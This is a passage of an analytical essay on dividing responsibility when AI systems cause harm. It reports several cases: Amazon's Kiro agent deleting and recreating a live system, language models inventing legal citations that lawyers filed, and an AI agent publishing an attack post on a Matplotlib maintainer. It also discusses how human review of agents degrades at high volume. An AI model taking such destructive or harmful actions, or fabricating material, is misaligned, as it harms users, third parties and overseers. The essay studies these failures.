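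So the theorem shows, at most, that one strict way of dividing responsibility fails above the threshold, not that nobody is responsible there. The paper usefully recommends stopping AI agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. Making an agent more transparent can also help, because in the model this lowers its autonomy score. The paper's claim that better transparency can't solve the problem is limited to a fixed level of autonomy.

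### Could the agent itself answer?

Tibebu and Shemtaga's scheme gives shares of responsibility to AI agents as well as people. Its suggested division would give two thirds of the responsibility to software if all three members of the clinic's loop could foresee an outcome equally well. It is not clear how software could act on that responsibility.

An AI agent can produce an explanation of its actions and an apology whenever somebody asks. But for Kiener, answering for an action means giving the reasons one took to justify it, which is more than reporting what caused it. Whether an AI agent has reasons in this sense is disputed. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that the actor could face consequences, and an agent with no money or career has nothing to lose unless people arrange otherwise.

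*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant for practical reasons, without settling whether AI systems are conscious or rational. New Zealand did this in 2017 when it made the Whanganui River a legal person. A society can grant only part of the bundle, so an AI agent might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote.

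Leibo and colleagues' main precedent for holding an AI agent accountable is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts therefore allow people to sue the ship itself, and if the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. In their example, an AI agent earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human to sue. But if the agent had a registered identity and some legal responsibilities, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

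One objection to giving AI agents legal personhood is that it would help humans escape responsibility. Cooper and colleagues warn that accountability can disappear when software replaces people, and personhood could give that loss a legal basis. A company could register its agent as a legal person, give it very little money, and tell anyone the agent harmed to sue it instead of the company. The agent would then act as a shell company, which is one of the obstacles that suing the ship was meant to get around.

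The ship example also suggests how to meet the objection. Seizing a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back, but a company that loses one copy of an agent can start another. The agent would need substantial funds or insurance of its own, and victims would need to keep any claims against the people behind it. With those safeguards, limited personhood could be useful for agents whose owners are dead or untraceable, where Leibo and colleagues' argument is strongest. It would do little for the pupil's parents, because the caterer, the product maker and the model developer are all companies they can already find.

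## Recent harms in which an AI output passed through several people

Philosophers mostly argue about responsibility using invented cases, but since 2025 companies, judges and school officials have had to deal with real ones. In each, an AI system produced something wrong or risky, several people passed it on or let it take effect, and somebody then had to explain publicly what had happened. The explanations divided responsibility in very different ways and rest on different kinds of evidence. The lawyers described below gave sworn statements, while the information about Amazon comes from anonymous employees and the company's press statement.

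### The agent that rebuilt a live system

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. Amazon also sells Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes code. In mid-December 2025, an AWS system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report covered in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The newspaper had four sources, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole set-up in which the system ran. Engineers sometimes do this deliberately with a test system because starting again can be quicker than finding a fault, but if customers are using the system, they lose access until it is rebuilt.

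Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It meant that somebody had wrongly set up a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the event. It called the interruption brief but did not give its length. It also flatly denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, a Particle.news digest of other outlets' coverage, adds that, according to Amazon, the permissions were broader than expected and Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

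These accounts differ more about blame than about events. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper's story is consistent with the permissions having been too broad. Narrower permissions or a better choice by the agent would have prevented the deletion, so the broad permissions and the agent's choice were both causes, in the same loose sense that the canteen assistant was a cause of the pupil's illness.

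Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. Amazon is right about the permissions, since anyone using that role could presumably have deleted the system. But the permissions only explain why the deletion was possible. An engineer with the same permissions would probably not have chosen to fix a fault in a live system by deleting it.

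Neither side has publicly named the people involved. The engineers who ran Kiro could have approved each step themselves. Whoever set up the role, who may have been one of them, could have limited its permissions. Managers decided how much review a live system needed and how hard to promote AI tools. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, they had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. The phrase "user error" covers the engineers and perhaps the person who set up the role, but not the managers, who may have made the error more likely.

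Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears a product it sells. It was more willing to blame software after a much more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Engadget notes it attributed to a bug in its automation software. But the Financial Times's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much they saw. AWS wrote an internal report on the December event, and if the company published it, it would probably show who had set the permissions and whether anyone had approved the deletion.

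Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. Only managers could have introduced this rule, so whatever the user got wrong, the company had left open a gap it could close. The rule isn't an admission of fault, since Amazon says it learns from every incident regardless of size. How much the rule helps depends on what the reviewer checks. If a colleague approves an engineer's access only once, at the start of a task, they won't see an agent's later decision to delete something. Requiring approval for each destructive command would show them that decision, but they may start approving commands without much thought if there are many.

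### A brief that nobody checked

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent these decisions or their contents. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jackie Lacey sued her insurer over its handling of a claim. Her lawyers wanted to see some of the insurer's internal notes, and the court appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, to handle the dispute. The lawyers' sworn statements are attached to his 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, so readers can trace the invented citations from one person to the next.

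Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, shared the work. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial. On 9 April he emailed his colleagues an outline for the brief instead of a fuller draft. He had researched it partly with AI tools, including Google's Gemini and two made for lawyers, but did not tell them. He later said he had already known the state bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to check his sources.

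An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he found himself, but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards, and believed Copeland's citations had already been checked. A partner at K&L Gates read the draft and commented on its argument and examples. He presumed somebody would check the citations before filing, but did not ask. Copeland's firm, Ellis George, took over the final stage and filed the brief on 14 April. Copeland assumed that whoever drafted it had checked the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

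Everyone on the team thus had a reason to believe that someone else was checking. The same could happen between the product maker and the dietitian in the school-lunch case, but they would have trouble seeing each other's work. The lawyers could have asked one another, and a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes.

The lawyers also missed a second chance to catch the errors. Wilner found the authorities persuasive enough to look up, but could not find two of them as the brief presented them. He emailed the lawyers at about four that afternoon. Copeland supplied replacements, the associate confirmed that they were accurate, and a new version arrived about two hours later. The associate wrote to Wilner that the two references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI research. The K&L Gates partner later said he had thought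 that trouble with formatting and filing had caused the problem, and that it was probably limited to those two references. Wilner thought this second filing was perhaps the most serious failure, because the lawyers had been warned by then.

K&L Gates argued that it deserved no penalty. It said that it blocked its lawyers from using such AI tools without special training, that none of its lawyers on the case had access to them, and that the firm had neither signed nor filed the brief. All of this seems to be true, but the rule covered only what the firm's own lawyers typed into AI tools, not AI research that a trusted colleague at another firm emailed to them.

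Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and found the lawyers' collective conduct "tantamount to bad faith". He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, and made each liable for the whole sum if the other didn't pay. He penalised no individual lawyer, because he found their admissions full and sincere, and he declined to name most of them in the order. He also threw out the briefs and refused Lacey's request for the insurer's documents because of what her lawyers had done, though he acknowledged that she was clearly not at fault.

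Dennis Thompson objects to blaming organisations because it judges everyone in them alike. Wilner's order partly avoids this. It imposes one penalty on the firms, but it describes separately how Copeland hid the source of his research and how the K&L Gates lawyers failed to check it. The order therefore held the individual lawyers to account for their own conduct without making them pay personally.

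### Three lawyers punished and their firm released

Two months later, another judge handled a similar failure in almost the opposite way. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing a former head of the state's prison system. The law firm Butler Snow, which was defending the official, filed two motions in May 2025 with five false citations. Johnson's lawyers noticed them and told the judge, Anna Manasco, who searched for the cases herself and could not find them.

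William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his two supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for authorities on two fairly routine points. He pasted the results into the drafts without looking them up, and returned the second draft at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford checked these additions for typing and grammar mistakes, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations added by his supervisors. The other supervisor, William Lunsford, did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second, concentrating on the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. Neither he nor Cranford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

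| Who | Part in the motions | Judge Manasco's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves, partner | Added the false citations | Reprimanded, removed from the case, referred to the state bar |
| Cranford, who worked under him | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | The same |
| Lunsford, head of the practice group | Skimmed one motion; allowed his name on both | The same |
| An associate | Received copies of emails; did not review the drafts | Released |
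| A fifth lawyer | None; Cranford added her name by mistake | Released |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 | Released |

The *Lacey* lawyers had never settled who would check the citations, whereas Butler Snow's team understood that whoever added a citation would check it. Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions. This arrangement saves time when supervisors are careful, but it meant that no one but Reeves was expected to catch his mistake.

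Cranford shared responsibility for the false citations because he was nearest the harm and should have checked the motions he filed, even though he was junior to the man who caused the problem. Manasco pointed out that even a spot check would have exposed the citations. Under American court rules, a lawyer's signature normally certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry, and he can't pass that duty to a colleague. Cranford understood the task and could easily have done it, unlike the dietitian in the school-lunch case, whose screen concealed the copied entry.

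Manasco also declined to blame Cranford or Reeves alone. Reeves asked her to spare his colleagues, saying the error was his. She held that Lunsford, who led the team, would have done nothing differently from Cranford and had never asked anyone to check. She was also troubled that, about three hours after she ordered the hearing, Lunsford asked to be excused from it before finding out how serious the problem was. All three received the same penalty and had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. Her reasoning fits Michael Davis's view that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it.

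Manasco's decision to release Butler Snow is easier to question. The firm had told its lawyers in 2023 that language models could produce convincing but false research, and it required written permission and full checks before anyone used them for that purpose. After the false citations came to light, it paid another firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and the review found no other fabrications. Manasco concluded that Butler Snow had acted reasonably. But its general counsel admitted that it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it. This suggests that the firm had warned its lawyers about language models but left in place a custom that let the models' mistakes through.

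The result also depended on the type of motion. Under the federal rule that normally covers false citations, a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. But that rule does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, such as these. Manasco called this an apparently unintended anomaly and relied instead on the court's general power to punish misconduct, which required her to find bad faith or its equivalent. She found neither in the firm's own conduct. If Reeves had put the same citations in a motion that the rule covered, Butler Snow would probably have shared the penalty.

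Wilner and Manasco also disagreed about deterrence. Wilner thought that losing a motion and paying costs would discourage other lawyers. Manasco listed his order among many recent ones and concluded that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. It is unclear whether her penalty works better. In March 2026, a judge in the same district, the Northern District of Alabama, relied on her order in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), where a lawyer had submitted invented quotations from ChatGPT and another AI application. Around the same time, a federal appeals court was considering penalties for a lawyer's unsupported quotations and citations in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, which Elrod describes as part of a wider debate about AI in legal drafting. These later cases don't show that the deterrent failed, since nobody can count the lawyers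 who checked their citations because of it.

### An alert that three people had already cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating crisps with friends after football practice when several police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and told him to get on the ground. According to his account in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025), they handcuffed and searched him and found only the crisp packet.

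The police had come because of Omnilert, a system that searches images from the school district's roughly 9,500 cameras for guns. It is a detector, not an agent, because it only sends an alert and people take every later step. The case is still relevant because the detector's mistake was corrected almost at once and the harm happened afterwards.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline. Omnilert sent its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a member of the county police who worked with schools had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported it to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local police station because it was after school hours. The first officers arrived at 7:23.

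The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated after several complaints. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district's alerts to principals were meant only to keep them informed, and it expected principals to work with its central security staff. But the principal received a text message linking to a video of what might be a student with a gun, and may not have thought the message was only for information.

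The principal opened the link on a phone, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone who did this could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they had also tried to reach the safety staff. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police told them that officers had cleared the school grounds.

The principal made a mistake, because the call came eleven minutes after the cancellation, and checking the messages again would have shown that the danger was over. The mistake is understandable, because a principal who ignores a real gun could contribute to several deaths, and this one had no obvious way to know that three trained people had already ruled out a gun. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it gave the inspector general no attendance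 logs, so investigators could not confirm this. They found only a few meetings and no individual training.

The police department had information that the officers it sent did not. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked for the county police, and ten people in that department had received it. Yet the officers went to Kenwood in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. As worded, the report did not indicate that it came from a camera system, or that anyone had examined the image and found no gun. Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so knowing the source of the report would have been a good reason for caution. The officers still had to decide how to approach a group of teenagers, but they did so without this information.

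After the incident, school officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended and that the principal had called without knowing about the cancellation. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the superintendent also defended using the system. Together, the officials' two claims direct attention towards the principal and away from the people who designed the notifications, though neither is false. The inspector general looked more at the arrangements for handling alerts, and recommended reconsidering how many people receive them, having everyone view them in the same app instead of in text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said that the report confirmed its own review.

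The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which analyzes moving objects and does not use race. That finding doesn't answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white. The investigators and the company also disagree about what triggered the alert. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand, while an Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image had made the packet look like a gun.

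### When the owner is unknown or the facts are

An AI agent published a post attacking a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Unlike the Baltimore student's family, who knew which school, police force and company to question, the maintainer did not at first know who ran the agent. According to his blog, the owner came forward anonymously some days later, in February 2026, shared the agent's instruction file and said that they had not reviewed the post before the agent published it. In Bovens's terms, the owner gave an account, but only by choice, and anonymity made it hard for anyone to demand a fuller one or to impose consequences.

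People can also settle on a culprit too soon. After a military strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in 2026, many people blamed an AI model before the facts were known. This is the scapegoating that Helen Nissenbaum warned about. If a model does contribute to a strike, people still decided to use it, supplied its information, and approved or failed to question the target, and an investigator needs to hear from each of them. If the model had nothing to do with it, the accusation misdirects the investigation. Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" blames the person instead of the software, but it also treats one cause as though it excluded the others.

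### How the cases compare

In the court cases and at Kenwood, people passed on AI output without important information about it. Copeland's outline looked like a senior lawyer's own research, and Reeves's additions looked like a supervisor's corrections. People trusted the citations because they trusted the colleague who sent them. A label saying that the material came from an AI tool would probably have led someone to check it. Such a label would not have helped the principal, who knew that the alert came from a detector but not that it had been cancelled, or Amazon's engineers, who knew they were using an agent.

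Involving more people did not reliably lead to more checking. At Kenwood, the three people assigned to review the alert got it right in two minutes, and the trouble came from also sending it to a dozen others. In *Lacey*, several lawyers handled the brief, but nobody checked the outline's citations until Wilner did. When a company responds to an accident by adding another reviewer, as Amazon did, this helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for and can see it.

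Blame did not always fall on the person nearest the harm. The officers who pointed their guns at the student were nearer than the principal, but the district's explanation focused on the principal's call. Wilner penalised no individual, and Manasco punished the supervisors as severely as the lawyer who filed the motions. Amazon came closest to the usual pattern by blaming an unnamed user. Four publicised cases can't show how common each result is. Lawyers are also unusual in having a clear personal duty to check what they sign, and they can do so in a few minutes with a legal database. Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the principal, who had little say over how the alerts worked, better than it fits Cranford.

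None of these cases is clearly a problem of many hands in the strict sense, where the group is responsible and no member is. Every lawyer who received the false citations could have looked them up. Kenwood comes closer, because the reviewers did their job, the principal had a partial excuse, and the officers acted on a report that left out the cancellation. But somebody in the district chose to send alarming images to people who were not supposed to act on them, and somebody decided how much training those people would get. The published findings don't identify who made these decisions, but whoever did may still have been at fault.

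How much outsiders could learn depended heavily on who was asking. Wilner demanded sworn statements on 15 April and received them three days later, including an account of who had assumed what. Manasco could order lawyers to appear in person even when one asked to be excused. Maryland's inspector general could question the principal but could not obtain attendance records the district did not supply. No outside body is known to have made Amazon explain its December interruption under oath. As a result, the public can find out what time Reeves returned his draft, but not who gave Kiro permission to delete a live system.

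## How blame comes to rest on the operator

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing some of the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation, by absorbing the blame when the system fails. A moral crumple zone forms when people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over what the system did. The way a company designs the system and the operator's job can be enough to produce one, even if nobody intends it.

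One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot needed that measurement, so it disconnected and left the flying to two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped once the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

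French investigators listed the warnings, the training and the crew's responses among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the Air France autopilot worked correctly, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

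### Why the operator is easy to blame

The operator is often the last person who could have prevented the harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level directly, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor's core melted. A local journalist said in a documentary twenty years later that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. But managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running. The accident also depended on that earlier decision.

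Operators are also easy to see. In 2018, American television repeatedly showed footage of a test driver glancing at her lap just before her self-driving car hit a pedestrian, but no footage showed her employer deciding how to supervise her.

Often a rule or a signature names the operator as the responsible person before any harm occurs. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as computers took over most of the flying. In 2015, Tesla proposed that its cars change lanes by themselves only after the driver clicked the indicator. That brief click would have made the driver the person who approved the manoeuvre.

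People judge the operator in hindsight. Student pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall, so the Air France crew's mistake looks baffling to people who don't consider that the crew was hearing several alarms at once. Htin warns in the legal commentary *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts may reason the same way about AI, assuming that because an accident happened, somebody must have failed to take a reasonable precaution.

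Punishing an operator is also much easier than correcting a design. A company can dismiss an operator the same day, and a prosecutor can charge her with a familiar offence. To hold someone responsible for a design, an investigator has to find out who chose it and show that a better one was available. The company may then have to rebuild a product that earns it money. If it instead attributes the harm to "user error", as Amazon did with the Kiro interruption, it can keep selling the product unchanged.

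The operator isn't always blamed. Elish treats the Therac-25 as a counterexample, because newspapers blamed the computer. She thinks this was partly because the radiation overdoses were discovered slowly, so investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer when the story became public. (She puts the delay at nearly two years, but the *New York Times* article she cites appeared about one year after the first overdose.) The Therac-25 had also plainly failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight, she argues, the automated systems behaved as designed, so the operators were the obvious ones to blame.

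### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such crashes to prevent new ones. It does not assign blame, and no one can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is still the best guide to what each party did.

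The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding, so that a false alarm could pass or the operator could act. After that second, the software still did not brake as hard as it could, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent a crash entirely. Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, but Uber had switched it off because the two companies' radars could interfere.

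The NTSB found that Vasquez had streamed a video on her phone for the whole trip and spent about a third of it looking down towards the phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* reports that Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the video was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber's staff on a work phone.

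Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely looked at the videos from the cameras facing the operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. So the company knew about the problem, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked a video of Vasquez, who had driven the same route 73 times.

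People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine improves because they have less to notice. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB faulted Uber for not guarding against it. The NTSB also faulted Arizona, which required no safety plan from companies that tested with an operator in the car, and still required none when the NTSB published its report twenty months after the crash.

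| Party | What the NTSB found | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she did not watch the road because her phone distracted her | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber's self-driving division | Contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision and no adequate measures against complacency | No criminal charge; civil settlement with Herzberg's family; lost permission to test in Arizona |
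| Arizona's transportation department | Contributed through insufficient oversight of testing | The NTSB recommended that the state require and review safety plans |
| Herzberg | Contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Killed |

Elish notes that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, did not mention any of Uber's managers, and sent the case back. The local prosecutors then charged the driver, Vasquez. At her sentencing in July 2023, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the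 car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

The NTSB may have made this result seem natural by calling Vasquez's inattention the "probable cause" and Uber's failings "contributing" factors. LAist reported this as a finding that she was the main cause, but the evidence doesn't clearly support that ranking. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, but she might also have lived if Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on or kept a second person in the car.

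The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had working brakes, and if the NTSB was right that she was watching a show while supervising a test car, she was seriously at fault and it was not a mistake to blame her. The case fits the idea better in that managers who knew operators used their phones, and then left those operators alone, faced no charges. Htin goes further and calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" for the design's failures. That is a fair description of the criminal case, but Uber did pay a settlement, and it later put a second person back in its cars and left Volvo's braking on.

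### What experiments show about blame

If people naturally blame the nearest human, they should do so when researchers show them invented accidents. The results are mixed.

In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both contributed to a harm. Participants put more blame on whichever had violated a norm, and this effect was no stronger for humans than for machines. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less, so people sometimes treat blame as a fixed quantity, although Michael Davis says it isn't one. Because the human and the machine acted independently in these stories, the studies don't test how people judge an operator whose job was to catch the machine's mistakes.

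*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which researchers asked almost 5,000 people about accidents where a human driver and an intelligent car had both made mistakes. The respondents blamed the human more.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking into bank accounts. Its three versions differed in how much the AI had decided for itself. About 160 people each read one version and rated how much blame the user and the AI deserved, from 0 to 100.

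| Version of the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Here, blame moved away from the human once the AI chose the method, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. But participants blamed humans more than AIs in the same role. In another study, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI ordered the hack and a person carried it out. The human scored about 87 for blame whether giving the order or obeying it, while the AI scored 57 for giving it and 47 for obeying it.

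Telling participants about other contributors also reduced the blame they placed on the user. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants judged the user less harshly but the AI about the same. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, lowered the user's blame for asking for money from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. An operator therefore has good reason to want the public to know who else was involved.

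The user in these stories sets a goal, like the planner who ran the menu agent, and, unlike the dietitian, does not review the output. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous conference abstract on a Utrecht University website, comes closer to the dietitian's case. Its 780 participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and wrongly gives one patient low priority, and the patient dies. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

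The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Participants judged her almost the same in the first two versions, and their ratings changed sharply only when she had no part. This should worry anyone who supervises an AI agent, because people apparently don't treat it as much of an excuse that a nurse who has to notice problems unprompted, among hundreds of decisions, is less likely to catch a particular error than one who must approve each decision.

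The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the arrangements. In the better version, the system responded to the considerations that people would think decisive, and somebody understood it well enough to answer for its behaviour. In the worse version, neither was true, and participants held the IT staff and the board, who had set up the system, more responsible. These effects were modest, accounting for roughly 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. The nurse's rating did not change, so participants did not blame the nurse any less for having to work with a worse system.

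These experiments support only part of Elish's argument. People can be harder on humans than on machines, and they may not excuse an operator even when the design was bad. But they readily blame designers, boards and developers when they know what those people did. After most real accidents, the public doesn't know this, at least at first. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies read stories that described each party's contribution, but people who followed the Tempe case saw the video of Vasquez more than a year before the NTSB published its full findings about Uber's supervision.

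Institutions seem more likely than ordinary people to let the other parties off, because police, prosecutors, companies and newspapers decide what the public hears and who faces a penalty. The experiments can't prove this, since none of them studied an institution. Elish would probably not object, as she writes more about media coverage and certification rules than about individual psychology.

### Explaining decisions that someone else made

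Some workers have to answer for automated decisions every day, even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, who could accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Five worked under systems that assigned shifts or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. The other five worked in banking, where software approved or refused loans and they had to tell customers the result.

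One banker said of customers who were refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only apologise, because the system had not shown him the reason. Two branch managers knew of customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought the software's assessments of these customers were wrong, but they could do little to add the missing facts or change the result.

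Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker remains accountable for an outcome that the AI now has the authority to decide. The bankers were accountable in that they had to explain the refusals, and they could not explain them well. Having to explain a refusal is different from being blamed for a death, and five interviews can't show how common the problem is. But a customer who gets no explanation may well conclude that the banker is incompetent or unhelpful. The bank could prevent this by giving its staff the reasons for each refusal and a way to have someone reconsider it.

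The doctors could overrule the software in practice as well as on paper, because their colleagues expected them to. A recruiting director could also reject the AI's recommendation, but he had less freedom in practice because, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If workers have to justify their decision only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing is easiest.

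### When there is too much to review

A reviewer with full authority over a decision may still not have time to understand it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) discusses companies where AI agents write software, automated tests check it, and a person approves each change before it takes effect. The paper says a responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity includes time, attention and access to the underlying material, so even an expert can lack it.

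The argument compares two rates. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and *H* is the number that a reviewer can properly check in that time. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand each change and reviews for six hours a day, *H* is 24 a day. If the agents produce 20 changes a day, she can check them all. If the company runs more agents and they produce 240, she has 90 seconds for each. She still has to approve them, so she starts to rely on quick signs that a change is fine, such as a message that it passed the automated tests.

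Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They say it occurs when *G* exceeds a threshold, *τH*, where *τ* depends on the difficulty of the decisions and the reviewer's experience and tools. Better tools can raise the threshold, but a company can always add enough agents to pass it. The company's records won't show when this happens, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read carefully or only glanced. Kilminster's signature on the Challenger recommendation similarly did not show what his engineers thought.

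They also argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse. Each test gives the reviewer another reassuring result to look at, so she spends less time reading the code and may eventually lose the habit. This could happen, but tests could also help. If a test reliably catches one kind of error, the reviewer can stop looking for it and spend her 90 seconds on something else.

The paper contains no data, and says its argument requires only that a threshold exists. A threshold means that human review must fail at some volume, but not that any particular company has reached that volume. It also doesn't show that review collapses suddenly, as the paper claims, rather than gradually getting worse. A reviewer with half the time she needs might still catch the most obvious mistakes. A company could test this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch at different speeds.

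The responsibility vacuum does not excuse everyone. Perhaps nobody understood a particular change, but somebody decided to give one reviewer 240 changes a day. That person had the authority to set the workload and could have worked out how little time it left for each change. Romanchuk and Bondar partly accept this, since they recommend making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system itself. They also limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes would do serious harm, so a company can avoid some of the problem by making agents' actions easy to undo.

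### When it is fair to blame the operator

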